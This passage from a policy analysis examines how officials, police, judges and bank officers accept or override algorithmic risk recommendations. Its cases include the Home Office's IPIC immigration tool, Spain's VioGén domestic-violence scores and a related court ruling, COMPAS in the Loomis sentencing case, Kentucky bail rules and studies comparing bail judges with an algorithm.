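| Duty: wrong ones accepted | 28 | 210 |
| **Duty: all mistakes** | **76** | **245** |

The duty prevents 36 mistakes per 1,000 cases with the better tool but adds 55 with the worse one. The officials are equally good at spotting errors in both columns, but when the tool is right 96% of the time, most of their rejections are mistaken (96 of 120). When it is right 70% of the time, most of their rejections are correct (180 of 250). On these assumptions, the duty breaks even when the tool is right about 86% of the time, because half of the rejections are then correct. To judge whether the duty does good, we therefore need to know how often the deterred overrides would have been right, and the tool's overall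 accuracy is only a rough guide to that.

The totals also count every mistake equally. In immigration enforcement, wrongly rejecting a recommendation may delay a removal or leave a case for later, while wrongly accepting one may contribute to detaining someone who should be free. Even with the better tool, which is right 96% of the time, the duty leads officials to accept 12 more wrong recommendations and reject 48 fewer sound ones. The duty therefore does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a sound one.

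The Home Office could reply that a ticked reason such as "pending application" shows the people who write the business rules which condition to fix, and that requiring a reason would help however accurate the tool is, if it stopped only unfounded rejections. But neither point explains why officials should not have to give a reason for accepting the advice. The rule writers would also learn from knowing what officials checked before they agreed.

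The Home Office could test the effect of the reason box, since IPIC already files cases as accepted, rejected or on hold. It could remove the box for a randomly chosen half of its teams for three months, then have experienced caseworkers review a sample of decisions from both halves without knowing which teams had the box. If the teams without the box rejected more cases and the reviewers agreed with most of the extra rejections, the box was discouraging caseworkers from making good overrides.

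### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to reduce deference is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs on 199 participants who made decisions with a simulated AI's help. One design asked for a decision first and then showed the AI's suggestion. Others made participants wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants still followed some wrong suggestions, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most.

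Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading animals' X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. People seem to become attached to an answer once they have recorded it. This is a smaller problem where the tool is often wrong, but where it is nearly always right, deciding first can lead to too many overrides, the opposite of the problem with IPIC's design.

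The method doesn't fit IPIC easily, because the recommendation is the reason the official opens the file. The Home Office could get round this by adding some cases to the queue that no rule had selected, hiding the proposed action, and asking the official what should happen next, if anything. IPIC would then show its recommendation, and the official could keep or change the answer. A record of both answers would show how much the recommendation changed officials' answers, which an acceptance rate can't. The added cases could also uncover people the rules had missed.

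Doing this for every case would use up the staff time that IPIC is meant to save. It makes more sense for a sample of cases, and for actions such as detention, where mistakes are hard to repair. For those actions, the Home Office could also require a reason for accepting the advice, including a specific detail such as the date of the latest medical note the official had read. For a change to how someone reports, ticking a box to accept or reject the advice would probably be enough. This wouldn't prove that anyone had checked the case, but it would remove the extra step that now applies only to officials who reject the advice or want more time.

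## Police risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

When software rates the danger to a woman who has reported a violent partner, Spanish police officers can raise the rating but can't lower it. Home Office officials, by contrast, can reject IPIC's advice if they tick a reason. A Spanish court has ruled on a case in which the rating was too low, nobody raised it and the woman was killed.

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén, the software police use to score domestic violence risk, in July 2007. It covers violence by men against current or former female partners everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, according to Instruction 1/2025, in which the ministry's security department sets the current rules (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025).

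### From a complaint to a risk level

When a woman reports her partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the man, the woman and any children. It has 35 indicators, such as death threats, use of a weapon or extreme jealousy. The officer, never the woman, marks each one as present, absent or not known, and is supposed to check her account against witnesses, relatives and documents. VioGén weights each indicator, adds up the weights and converts the total into a risk level.

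In the fourth version of the questionnaire, the highest possible total was about 77. A total up to 9.4 put a woman in the lowest level, and one above 45.3 put her in the highest. *Auditoría Externa de VioGén*, a 2022 audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reports that the designers chose these cut-offs partly to match the number of women at each level to the police resources available to protect them.

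VioGén originally had five levels: "not appreciated" (no particular risk detected), low, medium, high and extreme. Since 30 June 2025 it has had four, each with compulsory protection and a deadline for reassessment. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Main police measures | Reassessment due within |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Advice, emergency numbers, a 24-hour police contact, calls or visits | 60 days if a court has ordered protection, otherwise 90 |
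| Medium | Interview in person, occasional random patrols near her home, work and children's schools | 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent guard for the woman, intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours |

Officers use a second questionnaire for reassessments when nothing new has happened. If the woman makes a new complaint or the man breaches a court order, they repeat the first one. Since 2019 VioGén has calculated a separate homicide risk score, and it alerts judges and prosecutors when that score is high.

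At the end of 2021, 45% of the 69,469 active cases were rated "not appreciated", 42% low and 12% medium. Fewer than 1% were rated high or extreme.

### An override in one direction

Officers may override the software by raising the risk level if they see signs of danger in the case that the questionnaire doesn't cover and think the woman needs more protection. For instance, her sister might tell the police that the man has been asking relatives for the woman's new address. Under the Instruction, the final decision is the officer's, whether or not the officer agrees with the software, but officers can't lower a level they think is too high.

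The one-way rule makes sense because a woman may die if an officer wrongly lowers a level, while wrongly raising one mostly wastes police time. But police time is limited, and patrols assigned to one woman are not available to another. The rule also protects women from officers who don't believe them. One woman told Eticas that an officer had called her a liar, and that she waited at the station until the next shift to make her complaint to someone else.

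Officers may still be able to get a lower level by redoing the first questionnaire. They can do this until they send the case file to the judge, within 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the file. Redoing it is meant to replace "not known" answers with facts, but an officer could also change an answer to lower the level, as some Polish clerks did with the job-seeker score. There are no figures on whether this happens.

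Officers are commonly said to change about 5% of the risk levels. Eticas took this figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, which predates the questionnaires introduced in 2016 and 2019, because the Interior Ministry refused it access to the data. At one point Eticas also says that 95% of officers chose not to change the score, which is a different claim. If every officer raised one level in 20, 95% of the levels would still stay the same. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) attributes the 5% to external audits and police reports but cites only Eticas for it, so the evidence for the figure is still the 2014 work alone.

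The figure also doesn't show how often officers thought a level was too high. It does suggest that they seldom raise one, perhaps partly because of workload. Among 1,000 active cases distributed as in 2021, about 120 would be at medium. If officers moved 5% of the cases in the two lowest levels up to medium, they would add 44 cases, increasing the number at medium by more than a third. Each added case would need an interview, patrols and a reassessment every 30 days.

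Martínez Cristóbal, a legal scholar at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid, adds that the software makes officers write an extra report to justify disagreeing with it. That would be a one-sided duty to explain, like the one that discouraged doctors from prescribing antibiotics in the American trial. But the current clauses on raising a level don't require a report, and the Instruction allows officers to add any observations they consider appropriate. Officers don't have to give reasons for accepting the level either.

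### A woman rated as not at risk

On 17 September 2016 a woman reported her husband for violence to the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's two national police forces, in Sanlúcar la Mayor, near Seville. She also asked for a protection order. The Guardia Civil recorded her risk as "not appreciated", and a local judge refused the order. On 22 September her husband walked into a municipal equality office while staff were interviewing her, and she was so frightened that she could hardly speak. The office and the Guardia Civil were in contact on 10 October. Her husband killed her on 16 October, when her children were five and three.

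Her parents and children claimed compensation from the state. The Audiencia Nacional, a national court in Madrid that hears claims against ministries, ruled for the family on 30 September 2020 (appeal 2187/2019). Magro Servet (2021), a Supreme Court judge, reproduces much of the judgment in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*.

The hardest issue was causation, because the husband had killed her and Spanish law frees the state from liability if someone else's act was the determining cause of the harm. The court identified the killing, the judge's refusal of protection and the officers' failure to recognise the risk as three linked causes. It did not consider the refusal further, because a claim over a judge's mistake needs a separate procedure, which the family had not used. It then considered whether the killing was foreseeable and whether the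 authorities had failed to take precautions.

The police rating did not bind the judge, but the court called it specialised information that helps a judge assess the danger. The rating also determined how much protection the police would give. Because hers was "not appreciated", the woman received the same information as any other complainant, and without a court order there was no deadline for reassessing her risk. The court accepted that more protection doesn't always prevent a killing, but found it enough that the police had missed an existing risk and could have foreseen or prevented the murder if they had recognised it.

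### Why following the protocol was not enough

The officers had taken the complaint, informed the woman of her rights and passed her request to the judge. The court found that they had formally followed the rules and completed the risk assessment. It held that the deciding question was whether the rating itself was inadequate. Spanish law requires the police to prevent violence against women, and the court said this duty goes beyond automated data collection and requires specialised officers to follow up on the case.

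For the facts, it relied heavily on a dissent in the Council of State, the government's senior advisory body. The Council's majority had advised rejecting the claim because it saw no causal link between the police rating and the death. It suggested that the family could complain of judicial error instead. The dissent listed what the officers had in front of them or could have found out:

- A medical report recorded scratches on the woman's neck and chest and a bruise under her left eye. The husband had no injuries, although he claimed that she had attacked him.
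- She said he had forced her to have sex. She had also made an earlier complaint that he had threatened her with a knife, though she later withdrew it.
- His mother had witnessed the assault, but the dissent found no sign that the police had looked for witnesses to confirm the woman's account.
- The woman said that he had tried to kill his first wife with his service weapon when he was a policeman in the Dominican Republic. A treaty allowed Spain to request his criminal record there.

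According to the dissent, the level should have been high or extreme given this information. Its opening argument is weaker because it relies on the killing itself as proof that the rating was wrong. A killing can follow a correct low rating, just as a job-seeker with a 20% chance of finding work can find it. The medical report and the missing inquiries support the criticism much better because they don't depend on hindsight.

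The court awarded €20,000 to each parent and €70,000 to each child, €180,000 in total. The family had asked for about €376,000. The court awarded less partly because the police had caused the death only indirectly, and because it rejected the claim for lost income.

### How far the ruling concerns the software

The court described how VioGén turns the officers' answers into a risk level and noted that the officers could have raised that level. It criticised the investigation and the resulting rating, but in the passages that Magro Servet reproduces, it did not examine the weights or cut-offs or find a fault in the software.

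The record doesn't show how the rating came about. Officers may have left out important facts, which led VioGén to calculate a low total. Or they may have answered correctly, but the software's weights produced a total that was too low. In that case the software would be partly at fault, though the officers could still have raised the risk level. According to the dissent, there was no trace of the completed questionnaires, while the court held that the assessment had taken place. The court didn't need to determine the cause of the rating, because the state is responsible for both its software and its officers.

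The ruling establishes that police can't rely on a low VioGén rating when their own file contains evidence of greater danger. It doesn't establish that VioGén is unreliable. The reasoning also makes raising a level seem less optional, because the state can be liable if police leave the level unchanged when the evidence calls for more protection.

### What the 2025 rules changed

Instruction 1/2025 kept the one-way override for both first assessments and reassessments. Under the instruction, VioGén doesn't learn from data or change its own cut-offs, so it is easier to check than the self-learning systems that the EU's highest court excluded from passenger screening. Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) shows that the four levels were in use by October 2025.

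The ministry dropped "not appreciated", the lowest risk level, because the name suggested that there was no risk, although some of these women later suffered serious assaults. According to ministry figures in a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, about 8% of women at the lowest level and 14% of those at the low level reported being harmed again. The levels put the two groups in the right order, but 8% is high for a level whose name suggested no risk.

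A woman rated at the lowest risk level in 2016 would now be rated low, a level with a deadline for reassessment. Without a court order, the deadline is 90 days, which would not have helped the woman in Sanlúcar la Mayor, who died within a month. Officers must also reassess when they receive new information that could affect the risk, such as a report that the husband had burst into her interview, and this duty might have helped her.

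Closing a case has also become harder. Officers can't lower a woman's risk level by hand, but they can stop monitoring a low-risk woman if no court measures are in force and they find no objective conditions for another assault. They must also have contacted her at least once and reassessed her after a judge refused protection. The Instruction requires them to record these steps and the decision to stop monitoring. This partly makes up for the fact that officers don't have to explain why they accepted a level.

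Police must now also tell women their risk level and the main reasons for it, by a method that leaves legal proof. A woman who knows that the police have rated her risk as low can tell them about anything they missed. Of the 31 women whom Eticas interviewed, 35% had not known their risk level. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire, such as ambiguous questions or having to answer in a state of shock. The sample was small and came from a survivors' network, so it can't show how common these problems are.

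### Who gets the blame

Martínez Cristóbal argues that officials follow scores to protect themselves, which he calls "defensive digital administration". An official who contradicts the software has to justify the decision alone and takes all the blame if it goes wrong. If the official follows the software and it is wrong, people treat the harm as a failure of the protocol or a normal margin of error.

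The argument doesn't fit VioGén well. One of his examples is an official who lowers an abuser's alert level before the man attacks again but, as he points out, VioGén's officers can only raise a level. An officer who raises one unnecessarily wastes some patrols. Fear of blame should therefore push officers to raise levels more often, yet they leave 95% of them unchanged. Workload or agreement with the score better explains why they raise so few.

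His argument fits RisCanvi better, a score that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate, among other things, whether inmates will reoffend. Staff and judges consult it when they decide on temporary leave or parole. A judge who grants leave to an inmate with a high score can expect severe criticism if the inmate commits a crime while out. Following a low score is also risky, because a 2024 audit that Martínez Cristóbal cites found that the full version of RisCanvi missed 72% of the inmates who went on to reoffend violently.

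The 2020 ruling counts against the argument that following the software protects people from blame, since the state followed a low rating and had to pay compensation. But the officers were not defendants, and under Spanish law a public body can recover compensation from its officials only if they acted with intent or serious negligence. An officer who accepts a low rating without much thought may therefore still run little personal risk. The ruling gives the ministry a reason to improve training and supervision, but does much less to change the incentives of individual officers.

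Several officials can rely on the same rating in turn. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother, Itziar P., who asked a judge to stop her former partner from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both girls. The officer had relied on a questionnaire, and the judge had relied on the officer's report. To verify such a rating, a judge has to look at the evidence behind it, such as medical reports and witness statements. The report that VioGén sends to the court now lists how officers marked each indicator, so the judge can at least see where the gaps are.

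### Killings that no score can prevent

Martinez, Garcia and colleagues defend VioGén in a research poster. They consider it unreasonable to expect any algorithm to end all killings of women by partners or former partners. They think critics discredit a tool that seems to work reasonably well because it fails to do something impossible, or possible only with unacceptable harm to fundamental rights.

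According to the New York Times, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, or about 3 in 10,000 of the roughly 831,500 women in the system. Suppose an excellent tool identified 90% of the women who would be killed and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others. It would flag about 222 of the 247 and miss 25. It would also wrongly flag about 41,600 other women, so only about one in 190 flagged women would be among the 247.

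If all these women were at the extreme level, the police would have to guard more than 41,000 women permanently over the years and closely monitor the men the women had accused, many of whom would not have been convicted of anything. The calculation is rough, because police protection has probably prevented some killings that would otherwise be in the total.

VioGén also can't assess women who never go to the police. Eticas counted 475 women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén. Only 126 of them had reported the man beforehand.

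This defence of the tool doesn't excuse the rating in Sanlúcar la Mayor. The Audiencia Nacional held the state responsible because officers gave the lowest rating to a woman with documented injuries, although the complaint, the equality office's report and her statement to the judge all pointed to greater danger. The court didn't require the Guardia Civil to predict every killing.

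## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Judges in many American courts receive a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Unlike the Spanish officers who use VioGén, they can depart from it in either direction, but the rules on explaining their choice differ by state. Wisconsin judges who use a score in sentencing must name other grounds for the sentence. A 2011 Kentucky law instead required an explanation from judges who refuse to release certain defendants before trial. The most direct research on whether overrides improve decisions concerns bail, and in the leading study, most judges' overrides made decisions worse.

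### The score in Eric Loomis's file

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes his sentencing.

The background report prepared for the judge included an assessment by COMPAS, a tool that Northpointe designed for prison and probation staff. The tool uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, but the prosecutor cited them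 as sentencing factors. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools. He imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, with six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He had three objections:

- **Accuracy.** Northpointe treats the weights in its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was right.
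- **Individual treatment.** The score describes how people with similar records behave, while a defendant is entitled to a sentence based on his own case.
- **Sex.** COMPAS takes the defendant's sex into account.

The court answered the accuracy objection by saying that Loomis could check the report's 21 questions and answers, such as the one recording 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. This answers the objection only in part, because correct inputs don't show that the formula weighs them properly. The court accepted the second objection in part, saying that a sentence determined by the score would raise due process problems. But it expected judges to use their discretion, as corrections staff do. The state's Department of Corrections predicts that its staff will disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the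 tool doesn't capture.

The court found that including sex makes predictions more accurate for both men and women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it. He had not argued that COMPAS violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so the court did not decide that question.

### Considering a score without relying on it

The court upheld the sentence in July 2016 without dissent but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may use it as one factor when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting the conditions of probation or supervision, and judging whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, though it can't be the determining factor in that last judgment. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.

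These limits are hard to apply because a judge who rules out probation as unsafe has in effect decided on prison. The trial judge in Loomis's case cited the risk tools when ruling out probation, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence because he had other grounds.

Any pre-sentence report containing a COMPAS assessment must now include a written notice of these limits. The notice should also warn judges that:

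- Northpointe has kept the weighting of factors secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.
- It compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its designers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

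The court wanted officials to update the warnings as evidence changed. The warnings give a judge good reasons to doubt a risk score, though a similar warning did not stop the students in Skitka's study from relying too heavily on automated advice.

The court also required judges who use COMPAS to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. A judge who disregards the score need not say why, which is the reverse of the Home Office's rule for IPIC. Wisconsin judges must give reasons for every sentence, however, so no decision goes entirely unexplained.

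This duty is weaker if the other factors are not independent of the score, and they may not be. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, which the judge cited as a separate ground for ruling out probation, so the same arrests could count against Loomis twice. The seriousness of the crime was a more independent ground.

The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. But he said so after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and even an honest judge may not know how much the score influenced him. A provisional sentence written before he opened the COMPAS report would have been better evidence.

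Two justices wrote separately about these problems. Chief Justice Roggensack feared that readers would think the ruling let judges rely on COMPAS, when it only let them consider it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, because listing the other factors behind a sentence doesn't show whether the judge thought about the tool. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing to let Northpointe submit a brief, even though lawyers for both sides had been unable to answer many of the court's questions about COMPAS.

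### Kentucky's presumption of release

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under Section 431.066 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, judges "shall consider" a pretrial risk assessment. If a defendant is likely to appear for trial and unlikely to be a danger to others, the judge must order release without payment up front. The defendant either promises to return or agrees to pay a sum if they break the conditions of release.

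The judge, not the software, makes the finding of low risk that triggers release. A judge who distrusts a low score can find that the defendant is likely to flee, and the presumption of release then no longer applies.

The duty to give reasons is clearest for drug charges on which a conviction may lead to presumptive probation. Under another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, as it stood in 2011, the judge had to release such defendants unless they were a flight risk or a danger, and had to document the reasons for refusing. The judge therefore had to explain a departure from the presumption of release, even when following a high risk score.

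Wisconsin and Kentucky both require a court to explain its decision where judges or legislators feared a particular mistake. The Wisconsin court worried that judges would give a risk score too much weight, and the Kentucky rule guarded against needless detention.

### What judges did with the advice

Kentucky judges already received a risk level of low, moderate or high when a change in the law in June 2011 added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of advice from the effect of a prediction. She compared bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with those for high-risk defendants, for whom there was no such recommendation.

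Decisions not to set money bail rose by 50% for the low- and moderate-risk groups. Part of that rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, she attributed a 30% to 40% increase to the recommendation alone in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. People charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors were a simpler test, because judges could learn nothing new from their scores. For them, decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

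Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability, because a judge who followed it could share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant committed a crime. Her results fit that explanation, but they can't show what the judges were thinking. For the drug charges, the duty to document reasons for refusing release would also have encouraged judges to grant it.

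Evidence from elections also suggests that judges care about blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct barely changed, so following the tool more often under public scrutiny did not make their decisions noticeably more accurate.

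The economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky over a longer period and found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly. Many of the people spared money bail would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway. Unlike the effect of the antibiotic prompt, the changes faded while the rule was still in force, as judges returned to their old habits.

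Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises research by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. The tool did not bring the gains in public safety that its designers had expected. In a brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

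### The outcomes nobody sees

Judges' drift away from the scores is a problem only if the scores were better than the judges' own judgment. This is hard to test because a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit a crime only if a judge releases that defendant.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800. An algorithm set to release the same number would choose the 800 with the lowest risk scores. The algorithm would release 700 of the same people as the judge. The judge also releases 100 people the algorithm would have detained, and detains 100 it would have released.

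Of the 700 people the judge released in line with the advice, 91 later miss court or are arrested, as do 25 of the 100 released against it. The misconduct rate among the people the judge released is therefore 116 out of 800, or 14.5%. The algorithm's rate depends on how many of the 100 people the judge detained against the advice would have missed court or been arrested if released.

| Of those 100, number who would have missed court or been arrested | Algorithm's misconduct rate | Judge's misconduct rate |
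|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| 25 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 40 | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| 100 | 23.9% | 14.5% |

The judge's overrides made decisions worse if fewer than 25 of the 100 defendants would have offended or missed court if released, and better if more would have. The court's records can't show which is true, because those defendants were detained. They can't be assumed to behave like released defendants with the same scores, since the judge may have detained them for a good reason that the score missed.

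The people who build these tools also lack outcomes for detained defendants. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) describes methods for filling in the missing outcomes and notes that identifying them takes expertise in the field.

### Sixty-two bail judges and an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided the problem by comparing judges with one another. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The court assigned judges by shift, so defendants arrested at the same time and place came before different judges more or less at random.

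In the example, suppose a colleague sees a similar group and releases all 800 low-scoring defendants, of whom 104 miss court or are arrested. The first judge's 800 low-scoring defendants would probably have included about 104 such people too. Since 91 of them were among the 700 the judge released, about 13 were among the 100 the judge detained. Following the algorithm would have produced a rate of 13.0%, compared with the judge's 14.5%. The judge's rate was higher because 25 of the 100 higher-scoring defendants released instead missed court or were arrested.

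Real judges rarely allow such a neat comparison, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, and extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone. They did this at a range of score cut-offs to compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges didn't look worse simply for releasing more people.

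The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from one to six, one for missing court and one for new arrests. It recommended detention for anyone with the highest arrest score, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations. That overall rate is far higher than one would expect under Meehl's broken-leg test.

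Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The researchers also estimate that 69% did worse than someone picking defendants at random, though the margin of error runs from about 40% to nearly all.

The main finding depends on the trend line being right where few judges provide data. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. If they had not compared judges, the same assumptions would have put the share anywhere from 0% to 98%. The study appeared in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025.

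One objection is that the study counts a new arrest as misconduct, though an arrest doesn't prove that someone committed a crime. The study also tests the algorithm on the outcomes it was designed to predict, arrests and missed court dates. If police arrest some groups more readily for the same behaviour, a judge who took this into account could look less accurate than the algorithm.

### What the better judges noticed

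The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. This doesn't seem to be luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and used its information in much the same way. The two groups were also similar in experience, political affiliation and whether they had a law degree, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

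The difference seems to lie in how judges used case-specific information. These judges generally made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The report included details that the algorithm ignored, such as the defendant's address and any dangers noted by a pretrial officer. Angelova and colleagues found several patterns:

- The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were readier to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, which did predict it.
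- The weaker judges set money bail more often. The better judges more often required drug or alcohol treatment, supervision or no contact with a victim.
- After a case in which someone out on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though the later defendants had nothing to do with it. The better judges' rate didn't change detectably.

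The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about what they consider when setting money bail. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race. The sample is small and the judges were describing their own habits, but their answers fit the court records.

Both kinds of judge could write a specific and truthful reason, such as "no telephone number" or "has no money for bail and will enter treatment", so requiring a reason would not be enough to stop the weaker overrides. But if judges recorded their reasons in a consistent way, a court could check which reasons went with better outcomes, and either teach judges to use them or add them to the algorithm. The study's estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to justify punishing any one of them. The same limit matters when banks review staff who override credit ratings.

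### Trials that give judges the score at random

The most direct way to test a risk score's effect is to show it to judges in randomly chosen cases. A trial in Wisconsin did this with the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points system that courts in more than 40 counties use. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports that giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. A review, *Man and machine* (2026), cites a trial in which judges given this tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, though this includes decisions they would have made anyway.

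Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues analysed the Wisconsin data and reported in 2025 that the recommendations did not make judges' decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. This is compatible with the study of the 62 judges, because a tool can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. The Wisconsin analysis tested the tool's recommendations, including how cautious its designers made it. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranks defendants.

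A newer trial, in Utah, also assigned the recommendations at random. *Triage Score* (2026) uses this trial to develop a way of comparing judges alone, judges with the tool, and the tool alone. Because the researchers have all the information the judges had when they decided, they can compare detained and released defendants who looked the same to the judge, instead of relying on differences between judges. This works only if nothing else, such as a defendant's behavior in court, influenced the decision.

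In the Utah study, "release" means only that the judge did not require cash bail, so a defendant counted as released may stay in jail for another reason, such as a separate case. The 62-judge study counted defendants as released only if they actually got out, including those who paid bail.

### Aims that the score does not measure

A judge may override a score without disagreeing with its prediction. A judge who thinks a defendant is quite likely to miss court may still release her because she is the only carer for a small child. If she then missed court, a study that measures only misconduct would count the release as an error.

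Angelova and colleagues argue that this objection is weak in the city they studied, because the law there told bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also tested several versions of it. The results were similar when they counted only violent arrests, so the weaker judges did not seem to be concentrating on violent crime. Nor did those judges seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of all judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among people with the same risk, and more accurate judges tended to be fairer too.

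These tests can't rule out scattered acts of mercy, like the one for the carer, that don't follow the categories the researchers examined. But a bail judge in that city who released people out of mercy would depart from the law as well as the score, so the researchers can still say the judge did badly at the task the law assigned.

Sentencing differs from bail because judges may lawfully pursue several aims. The Wisconsin court listed deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from the public, while COMPAS addresses only treatment needs and the risk of reoffending. The leniency of Virginia's judges towards young defendants may serve an aim the score misses, since a 19-year-old may be more likely to reoffend than a 45-year-old who committed the same crime, yet deserve less blame. The finding that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm therefore doesn't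 automatically apply to sentencing.

Written reasons can help distinguish overrides based on a prediction from those based on an aim. If a judge writes "His sister will drive him to court", someone can later check that prediction against the record. A judge who writes "He is 19 and would lose his apprenticeship in prison" is stating an aim, which an appeal court can accept or reject whatever the defendant does next. Without the reasons, the data would show only that the judge overrode the score in both cases.

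## Bank overrides of credit ratings and money-laundering alerts

A bank usually finds out whether a borrower repaid, even if an officer changed the borrower's rating, whereas a court can't learn what a detained defendant would have done if released. EU law makes use of these repayment records by requiring banks that rate borrowers with their own models to record every override, name the people responsible and later check how those borrowers performed. American regulators, by contrast, said in October 2025 that banks need not record why they decided against reporting a customer after a money-laundering alert.

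### How a borrower gets a grade

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose money. Regulators let some EU banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need for each loan. In June 2024, the banks supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) used such models for about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposure (ECB, 2025).

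For a business borrower, the model typically combines figures from the company's accounts, its payment record and an analyst's answers to set questions, such as how well the company is managed. A fixed formula turns these into a rating grade. Each grade has a probability of default, the estimated chance that a borrower with that grade will default within a year, which the bank calculates from past default rates. A borrower is in default if it is more than 90 days behind on a significant debt, or if the bank concludes that it is unlikely to repay in full unless the bank takes action such as seizing collateral.

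A credit officer may have information that the rating formula doesn't use. If a furniture maker's latest accounts look healthy but the customer that bought 60% of its output has just gone bankrupt, the officer can lower the company's grade. If another company's accounts show a large loss from a fire but its insurer has since paid, the officer can raise its grade.

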